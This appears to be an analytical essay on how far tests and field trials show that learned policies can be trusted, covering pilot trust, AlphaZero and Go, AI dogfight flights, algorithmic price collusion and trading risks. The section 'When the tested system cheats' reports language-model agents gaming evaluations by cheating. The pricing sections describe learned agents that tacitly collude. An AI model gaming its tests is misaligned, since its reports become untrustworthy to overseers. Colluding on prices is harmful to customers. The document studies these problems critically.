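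In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention. The Air Combat Evolution programme partly funded the study. Participants carried out other combat tasks while the aircraft flew live combat manoeuvres under simulated control by autonomous agents. With the attention system, participants' task performance and trust rose and their mental workload fell.

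This result is encouraging for cockpit design, but the reported change is only that pilots trusted the autonomous agents more. The attention system was meant to change what pilots looked at, not how well the agents flew. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, an increase in trust that does not come from better flying is not evidence that the trust is warranted. The increase would still be an improvement if pilots had previously trusted the agents too little.

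Scielzo and Lin came closer to testing calibration by varying the quality of the advice. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience each flew simulated missions against air defences while directing four drones. In each mission, the drones' combined sensors gave each of five possible targets a confidence score, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. In some cases the score was misleading and the target was a decoy. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

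Average trust was 3.82 out of 5 in the two missions that began with good recommendations and 2.37 in the two that began with bad ones. Participants also followed the system more often and identified more targets correctly when the first recommendations were good. Their trust therefore responded to the system's accuracy, but seems to have tracked it only coarsely. Trust did not differ significantly between a mission with five good recommendations and one with three good followed by two bad, or between a mission with five bad recommendations and one with three bad followed by two good.

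Scielzo and Lin conclude that first impressions anchored trust. If so, an enemy could let a system succeed in its first few encounters and attack it once the pilot had stopped checking. The finding needs to be replicated, because a study with a sample of 28 could easily fail to detect a moderate difference. The paper's text and mission table also differ on the order of good and bad recommendations in two of the four missions.

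*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots each monitored four drones in six simulated scenarios, four of which included a faulty drone. The researchers found no significant drop in the pilots' trust in the other drones, although earlier laboratory work had suggested that one unreliable device lowers trust in the rest. Dealing with the faulty drone did increase the pilots' workload.

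The pilots were right to keep trusting the other drones in this simulation, because those drones worked. If a real drone fails because of a broken sensor, the pilot also has little reason to trust its neighbours less. But if it fails because an enemy has found a flaw in its learned policy, every drone running that policy has the same flaw, and the pilot should trust all of them less. The pilot therefore needs to know why a drone failed as well as which one. Lyons stresses that the sample was small and that other researchers need to repeat the study.

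### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

An expert could try to learn a superhuman strategy and judge its moves herself, instead of deciding whether to trust it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, ran the most direct test of whether this is possible. They looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players don't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

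They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activations. AlphaZero's tree search produces a line of play that the program prefers and others that it rejects. Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the activations at the same depth in a preferred and a rejected line. The team looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every depth. Suppose a tiny network has three activations, which are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 5 and 3, so it picks out something that the preferred line has more of. Reversing the inequality finds ideas about what to avoid.

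The search started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in training. Many of the vectors still represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the team applied two filters:

- Teachability: a concept had to help an earlier version of AlphaZero. The team chose a version that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
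- Novelty: a concept had to be easier to reconstruct from activations in AlphaZero's own games than from those in grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

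| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Three moves later it gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. By the usual count this loses three points of material, but the pawn move had exposed Black's king, and White had the better position. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four.

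All four players improved, but one of them accounted for almost half the total gain. The other three together went from solving 13 of 40 puzzles to 19 of 39, which could be luck. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. With results this mixed, the standard error should be at least about 0.3, so the gain is probably real but less certain than reported.

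The study also had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned only that the puzzles called for strange moves, or the last set may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they argue that grandmasters already look for unusual ideas. They did include a control when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. A similar comparison with a larger group of grandmasters would show whether people learn the concepts themselves.

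The experiment is a proof of concept, which suggests that the best human experts can learn part of a superhuman strategy from lines of play, without a verbal explanation. It also shows that expert judgement is a weak check on AlphaZero's moves. World champions chose AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of these deliberately difficult puzzles before the lesson, and in just under half afterwards. If they had vetoed every move they would not have played themselves, they would have rejected more than half of AlphaZero's choices even after the lesson.

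### What Go players have learned from programs

The record for Go is much longer, because professionals have trained with neural-network programs for years. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 to see whether players now leave more of the board unsettled, as strong programs do.

The researchers measured the "tension" of Go positions. In a high-tension position, one move can affect several parts of the board at once. To measure tension, KataGo first estimates who will end up owning each point on the board. The software then adds a stone at random, records which groups of stones and disputed areas change hands together, and repeats this many times. Areas that affect each other strongly get strong links, and the tension of the whole position is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of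 link strengths. For example, two areas joined by a link of strength w have a tension of w, and three areas all joined to one another by such links have a tension of 2w.

Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. It is now close to the tension in games played by strong programs. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the change to professionals learning from AI.

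The timing supports only part of that claim. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, so it cannot have caused a rise that began eight years earlier. Cerioli and colleagues point out that programs based on tree search, such as Crazy Stone, had appeared by the time the rise began. But these were not yet superhuman, and other changes in professional Go could have had the same effect. The peak just after AlphaGo's victory is better evidence, especially as another study found that professional openings changed fastest in the same period. But no comparable group of professionals went without the programs, so nobody can say how much of the change the programs caused.

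Higher tension does not mean better play, either. Among amateurs, tension falls as players improve, because beginners create it by starting local fights they cannot resolve. Cerioli and colleagues also found that human error rates rise through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while those of tournament programs seem to stay low. Professionals may have adopted a more complex style without fully mastering it. The tension measure also depends on KataGo's estimates. The team checked these against Leela Zero, but the ring attack beats both programs, so they may misjudge some of the same positions.

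Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier research on board games that linked exposure to AI with better moves and more new ideas, but also with players converging on fewer patterns. This convergence could put players at a disadvantage in a contest, because an opponent who studies the same program can prepare for those patterns.

The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team copied the ring attack from the trained attacker's games, which is simpler evidence of what a person can learn from a program. The grandmasters' answers counted as correct if they agreed with AlphaZero, but the expert could test what he had learned by winning games, so he did not have to trust the attacker.

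## Flight trials and observed deployments

An air force can test a learned policy in a real aircraft without going to war. Since 2020, developers have moved air combat agents (learned policies together with the software that runs them) from simulators into real fighters. However, the enemy in a flight test may be simulated, and most accounts of the flights come from the companies that built the agents or the agencies that paid for them. In markets, sellers and traders already use automated systems every day, and economists have tried to measure the effects from outside.

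### Dogfights in a simulator

In August 2020 DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition in simulated dogfighting, or air combat within visual range. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat seven other companies' agents and then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot.

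Both aircraft and their weapons were simulated. Heron's agent had exact information about both aircraft, which Aviation Today (2020) notes never happens in real combat. The fights involved only guns, and the agent did not have to follow the air force's training rules, such as the one against passing within 500 feet of another aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that the pilot, call sign Banger, first followed those rules, then tried to work out how the agent fought. He never hit it, but he survived longer in each successive fight.

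Five wins in five independent trials would still be consistent with the agent losing up to 45% of such fights. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because Banger was better informed in each successive fight, and nobody knows how a fiftieth would have gone. The Next Web (2020) quotes DARPA's programme manager, Daniel Javorsek, as saying that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed", and mentions that the agent may have exploited an artefact of the simulator.

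The runner-up is better documented. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe PHANG-MAN, which Lockheed Martin trained with deep reinforcement learning. It has three separately trained policies and a selector that picks one of them ten times a second. One policy manoeuvres for a position behind the opponent, and the other two concentrate on shooting, one more cautiously than the other. The simulator did not model individual shots. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a range of d feet, the damage per second was

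(3000 − d) / 2500

so an aircraft did ten times as much damage from 500 feet as from 2,750.

PHANG-MAN also won 5–0 against a pilot who had graduated from the weapons instructor course, but it lost the final to Heron's agent. Because the two agents had identical records against human pilots, a buyer could not have used those records to predict which agent would win when they met.

Before the final, the team played 13 versions of PHANG-MAN against three opponents, 100 times each, and entered the version with the largest overall margin of wins over losses. One opponent was the cautious shooting policy, which was also one of the agent's three components. The chosen version won 62 of its games against that policy, drew 12 and lost 26. A selector that always picked the cautious policy would have broken even on average, so switching between policies helped. But the cautious policy won its 26 games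 even though it was fixed and had not trained specifically to beat the finished agent. Pope and colleagues do not report training an opponent solely for that purpose, and KataGo's losses suggest that such an opponent might have done much better.

Pope and colleagues also found that the outcome of a fight could depend on the computer running the agent. When they ran the same network on a different type of graphics processor, identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about a millionth. The agent acted 50 times a second, so these differences accumulated, sometimes enough to change who won. The team suspects that the processors round numbers differently, and responded by training the policies on values cut to six decimal places and actions cut to two. An air force that tests an agent on one computer and installs it on another would therefore need to check that the test results still hold.

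### Real aircraft with perfect information

In December 2022, agents from four developers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16. A safety pilot was on board, and the adversaries and weapons were simulated. Singletary and colleagues later tested their guard on the same aircraft with a human pilot at the controls. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, as saying that the team met no major issues but saw some differences from the results in simulation. He did not describe these differences. Developers need to know what they were, because a small difference in turning rate may be easy to correct, whereas a manoeuvre that works only in the simulator could lose a fight.

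According to Hefron in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulated fights, but the simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added one before flying against a crewed opponent. The simulated wins are therefore weak evidence of how well the agents would fight within the aircraft's limits.

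In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. The pilots began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to head-on encounters in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights, according to an air force news article, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). This is direct evidence that a learned policy can fly close to another aircraft without endangering it, at least in these tests. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the policy fought well, because Hefron declined to reveal who won, citing classification.

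The agent faced a real opponent but did not have to find it, because it received all the data it needed about the adversary directly rather than through sensors (Search, 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*). Search, a test pilot for remotely piloted aircraft, points out that this data may contain fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors can produce megabits every second. Radar can give ambiguous ranges and speeds, an infrared camera can lose an aircraft against the sky, and a warning receiver can report a threat that isn't there. Search also lists "non-cooperative adversaries" among the things the X-62A did not yet deal with. An enemy would try to hide its position or send false signals, so the trials left out a large part of the strategic problem.

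The flights are also hard to count as repeated trials of one system. Hefron says pilots never had to take control from the agents in the 21 flights before the dogfights. If these had been independent trials of one fixed policy, they would be consistent with a takeover rate of up to 13%. But Kohler says the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights, and The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the team reprogrammed the agents almost daily. Developers learn a lot by correcting faults overnight and flying again, but the last version may have made only a few of the 21 flights.

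### A crewed opponent beyond visual range

At longer ranges, pilots cannot see each other and depend on their sensors and information from other aircraft. In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German defence company Helsing tested an agent called Centaur under these conditions in a Gripen E fighter. Helsing (2025) says Centaur uses self-play reinforcement learning. The companies announced three flights, the first on 28 May. In the third, on 3 June, Centaur flew against a crewed Gripen D.

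This trial was more realistic than the X-62A dogfights in an important way, because both aircraft were real and Centaur tracked its opponent using sensor data. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the weapons were simulated and an airborne early-warning aircraft supplied targeting data to both sides. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire. According to Helsing's statement, reported in Taylor's *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter* (2025), a safety pilot was ready to take over.

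Saab (2025) says the team varied the starting distance, speed and angle of approach, and sometimes cut off the command-and-control data to test the agent's robustness. Data loss is a realistic problem, but false data could be worse. An agent that loses a data link can fall back on its own radar, while one that receives a false position may attack the wrong part of the sky and leave itself exposed. Saab does not report testing the agent with false data.

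Saab and Helsing call the flights successful, but their announcements don't include the number of engagements or who won them. Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab's chief innovation officer, said it was "not a given" that a human pilot would beat an AI-supported opponent. His opinion is informed, but his employer sells the aircraft. Helsing's head of AI estimated that Centaur gained the equivalent of about 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours of simulation. Saab describes three flights in the Gripen E, but Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* reports that the first two took place in a simulator, and that in the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. If Shephard is right, the evidence from real flight comes from a single sortie.

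### Twenty-seven intercepts

In August 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that an agent flying the X-62A had carried out 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet in eight flights with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The agent's task was to fly into a position from which it could attack the jet, which it located with an infrared search-and-track sensor in a pod under the X-62A. A company executive said the flights demonstrated that the AI could turn sensor data into action "effectively and reliably".

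The flights support the word "effectively" much better than "reliably". If the 27 intercepts were independent trials and the agent made no failed attempts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be

1 − 0.05^(1/27) ≈ 0.105

or about 10%. A failure rate of one in ten might be acceptable in a demonstration but would be very costly in a war.

The true bound may well be higher, because Lockheed Martin gives the number of intercepts but not the number of attempts. If the agent made 30 attempts and failed three times, for example, the observed failure rate would be 10% and the upper bound about 24%. Intercepts on the same flight share weather, sensor and software version, so a problem with any of these could affect every intercept on that flight. If only the eight flights count as independent trials, the upper bound is 31% even with no failures.

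Lockheed Martin does not describe how the T-38's pilot flew, so it is unclear how difficult the agent's task was. An aircraft on a steady course tests whether the agent can use sensor data, while one that turns away, changes height and releases decoys also tests its strategy. The trial would reveal little about the agent's exploitability unless the pilot had practised against it.

### From a standard F-16 to four against four

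DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), uses ordinary F-16s fitted with a kit called VENOM that lets an agent fly them. DARPA (2026) announced the first such flights on 16 July at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can switch between human and AI control. According to Aerospace America, on the programme's first autonomous flight a test pilot took off, handed control to the software and took it back to land. DARPA reports no combat, even against a simulated opponent, so the flight is evidence about the connection between the agent and the aircraft rather than the agent's skill in combat.

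James Valpiani, the DARPA programme manager, told the magazine that agents on earlier X-62A flights had "perfect" information and worked with simulations instead of live sensors. In the VENOM aircraft, they will have to use the same sensors and communications as the rest of the fleet. He described a sequence of tests similar to a new pilot's training:

1. basic dogfighting manoeuvres;
2. one aircraft against one, at distances that grow until the pilots can no longer see each other;
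3. two against two, where an agent must also communicate with a partner and avoid colliding with it;
4. four against four, which takes a new human pilot perhaps one to two years to become proficient in.

The agents will eventually also face electronic warfare and simulated missiles. These steps bring back complications that the earlier trials removed, and several match the sources of complexity that Andrulis and colleagues listed, such as collaboration, uncertainty and opponents who adapt. DARPA's web page for the *AIR* programme describes sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions and deception as "previously avoided" areas of research. If an agent fails when the team adds a second aircraft, the order of the tests will also help the developers find the cause.

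After the first flights, Valpiani said in DARPA's announcement that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI". He had led the Test Pilot School during the 2023 dogfights and knew their classified results, so his caution carries more weight than an outsider's would.

Saab has also flown its own agent, which controlled a Gripen E autonomously in scenarios beyond visual range, Airforce Technology reported on 4 November 2026. Saab says its agents build up simulated flight hours and refine their decisions against set objectives. This description fits reinforcement learning but does not mention it by name. The Airforce Technology report does not give the number of flights, the results or any information about an opponent. Shephard Media's *Saab's flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab nevertheless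 expects operational testing or use within months.

Saab's Peter Nilsson has said that an hour of simulated flying on the company's new computing system can generate data equivalent to a billion flight hours for a human pilot, but that data covers only what the simulator contains. In the Swedish news article *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen* (Dagens PS), Nilsson says the harder question is how to turn the successful flights into a dependable capability.

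| Trial | Aircraft | Opponent | Information about the opponent | Published result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, August 2020 | Simulated | Simulated aircraft flown by a pilot | Exact | Agent won 5–0 | Organiser |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Real | Simulated | Simulated | Some differences from simulation | Funding agency |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Real | Crewed F-16 | Supplied directly to the agent | Safety switch not used; winner classified | US Air Force and funding agency |
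| Centaur, June 2025 | Real | Crewed Gripen D | Sensors and an early-warning aircraft | No wins or losses given | Makers of the aircraft and the agent |
| X-62A, announced August 2026 | Real | T-38 | Infrared sensor | 27 intercepts; attempts not given | Developer |
| VENOM F-16, announced July 2026 | Real | None mentioned | None mentioned | Agent flew the aircraft | Funding agency |
| Saab's agent, announced November 2026 | Real | Not described | Not described | Agent flew the aircraft | Manufacturer |

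Published results have become less informative as the trials have become more realistic. The only complete score comes from a fully simulated competition.

### Pricing in simulation and at the pump

Pricing produces far more field data than air combat because a shop or petrol station can change its prices many times a day in competition with real rivals. However, it is hard to find out which prices came from a learned policy.

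In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which two sellers repeatedly set prices using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the return from each action in each situation. Each seller chose from 15 prices and remembered only what both had charged in the previous round. This gave each seller 225 situations and 3,375 estimates, few enough to store in a table without a neural network. The sellers could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate, but they still tended to settle on prices above the competitive level. On average, they earned roughly 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought.

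To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for one round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. This response can make a price cut unprofitable. Suppose two shops each make $200 a round by charging $10. The first cuts its price to $9, attracts every customer and makes $300. If the rival then matches the $9 price for three rounds before both return to $10, the first shop makes $150 in each. Its total over the four rounds is $750, compared with $800 if it had kept its price at $10. A system that has learned this pattern will not undercut its rival.

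A seller who tested such a policy for profit would have good reason to rely on it, but the policy would succeed at the customers' expense. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, it is trustworthy with respect to the seller's contract. A competition authority would judge the policy by a different contract, but may find no agreement between the sellers to prosecute.

It is less clear that sellers could learn this behaviour in a real market. The simulated systems needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to stabilise, and a shop that changed its price once an hour would take about 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds. The shop could train its system in a simulator first, but the system might then learn to cooperate with a simulated rival whose software behaves differently from a real rival's.

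In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for effects of pricing software in a real market, German petrol retail. The software became widely available in 2017, but the researchers did not know which stations used it. They inferred this from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to rivals. Stations may adopt software because their margins are already changing, so the researchers also used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to help separate cause from effect.

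Margins rose at stations that appeared to have adopted the software, but only where they had competitors. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. An earlier version of the study, from 2020, put the increase in two-station markets at 28%. This pattern fits a reduction in competition much better than it fits improved demand forecasting or lower costs, which should have benefited stations without rivals too.

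The stations' algorithms are not known to use deep reinforcement learning, or even to have learned their high prices by trial and error. A hand-written rule that promptly matches every price cut could also discourage rivals from cutting. In Calvano and colleagues' study, the learning method certainly produced the prices, but the market was artificial. Assad and colleagues studied real customers and margins but had to guess which stations used the software. The studies give regulators good reason to ask sellers for records of their pricing software, but there is too little evidence to conclude that learned policies are colluding at petrol stations.

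### Trading systems and financial regulators

Trading firms have even stronger reasons to keep their methods secret, since a competitor who understands a strategy can trade against it. Regulators have therefore mostly described what learned systems might do. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, published *Financial Stability in Focus*, a report on artificial intelligence. It warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and react to a market shock in the same way, making it worse. It also said that a model could learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely, or manipulate a market without its manager intending or noticing it.

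A firm that tests only its own system could miss risks that arise when other firms use similar ones. Suppose ten funds each train a trading policy on past data, in which selling after a 3% fall in prices usually limited losses. Each policy passes its test, because one fund's sales would barely have moved the historical price. Once all ten funds use their policies, the first sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, contributing to a crash that none of the tests included.

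Simulation gives some support to the possibility of collusion. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), informed traders that learned by reinforcement in a simulated market earned profits above the competitive level without communicating. In some conditions, they learned to punish anyone who traded too aggressively. In others, they shared a learning bias that made them give up too soon on aggressive strategies after bad results. An investigator who looked only for retaliation would miss this second kind of collusion, which involves no threat.

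Regulators also lack the data to tell how common such systems are. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reported in October 2025 that authorities' monitoring of AI adoption was still at an early stage. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for their wait-and-see approach and urged them to run AI-specific stress tests. Such tests could address the problem of the ten funds if they put several firms' systems into the same simulated market, but the firms would have to hand over the systems they actually use.

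### When the tested system cheats

The trials and studies so far assume that the system being tested does not interfere with the measurement. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents, which write code and operate software, and some of these agents have learned to obtain a good score without doing the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In June 2026 it obtained values of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and it did not consider any of them robust. Suppose an agent honestly completes four out of ten long tasks, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards those runs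 and 70% if cheating counts as success, so it falls below the 50% threshold only under the first rule. More runs would make each percentage more precise but would not settle which one to use. Cheating that the tester did not notice would inflate all three.

### Which results become public

Field evidence can reveal problems that simulations would miss, however many are run, because the simulator's builders did not know about them. The X-62A team saw its agents behave differently in the air than in simulation, and Assad and colleagues could observe how real rivals and customers responded. Field trials also test the whole chain from sensor to action, including the pilot who has to take over. However, there are few such trials, and outsiders see only some of the results.

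A company that sells aircraft or software has an obvious interest in announcing a successful flight, and little reason to issue a press release about an agent that lost. Even if nobody lies, this can make chance look like skill. Suppose 20 companies each build an agent that wins half its fights, and each agent flies five fights. The chance that at least one of them wins all five is

1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 0.47

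so there is almost an even chance that some company will be able to announce a 5–0 victory. A reader who sees only that announcement cannot tell it from the record of a much better agent.

Operators have other reasons to keep results secret too. An air force that published its agent's losses would show its enemies which situations to create. It might also conceal victories to keep enemies from preparing, so Hefron's refusal to reveal who won the 2023 dogfights is not evidence that the agent lost. A seller that described how its software kept prices high might face a competition inquiry. A trading firm that admitted a costly failure could lose its investors as well as expose its strategy.

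Some failures also go unrecorded because nobody recognises them. A safety pilot notices when an aircraft flies too close to another, but may not notice that the agent missed a better manoeuvre, or that it always turns the same way when an opponent approaches from below. An opponent who discovered this pattern would have no reason to report it before exploiting it.

A buyer can correct for part of this by agreeing on the number of attempts and the definition of success before the flights begin, then requiring a record of every attempt and every software change between them. An air force can show that record to independent testers while keeping it secret from others. A record of Lockheed Martin's eight flights would let a tester check whether the 27 intercepts came from 27 attempts or 40, and whether the same version of the agent made them all.
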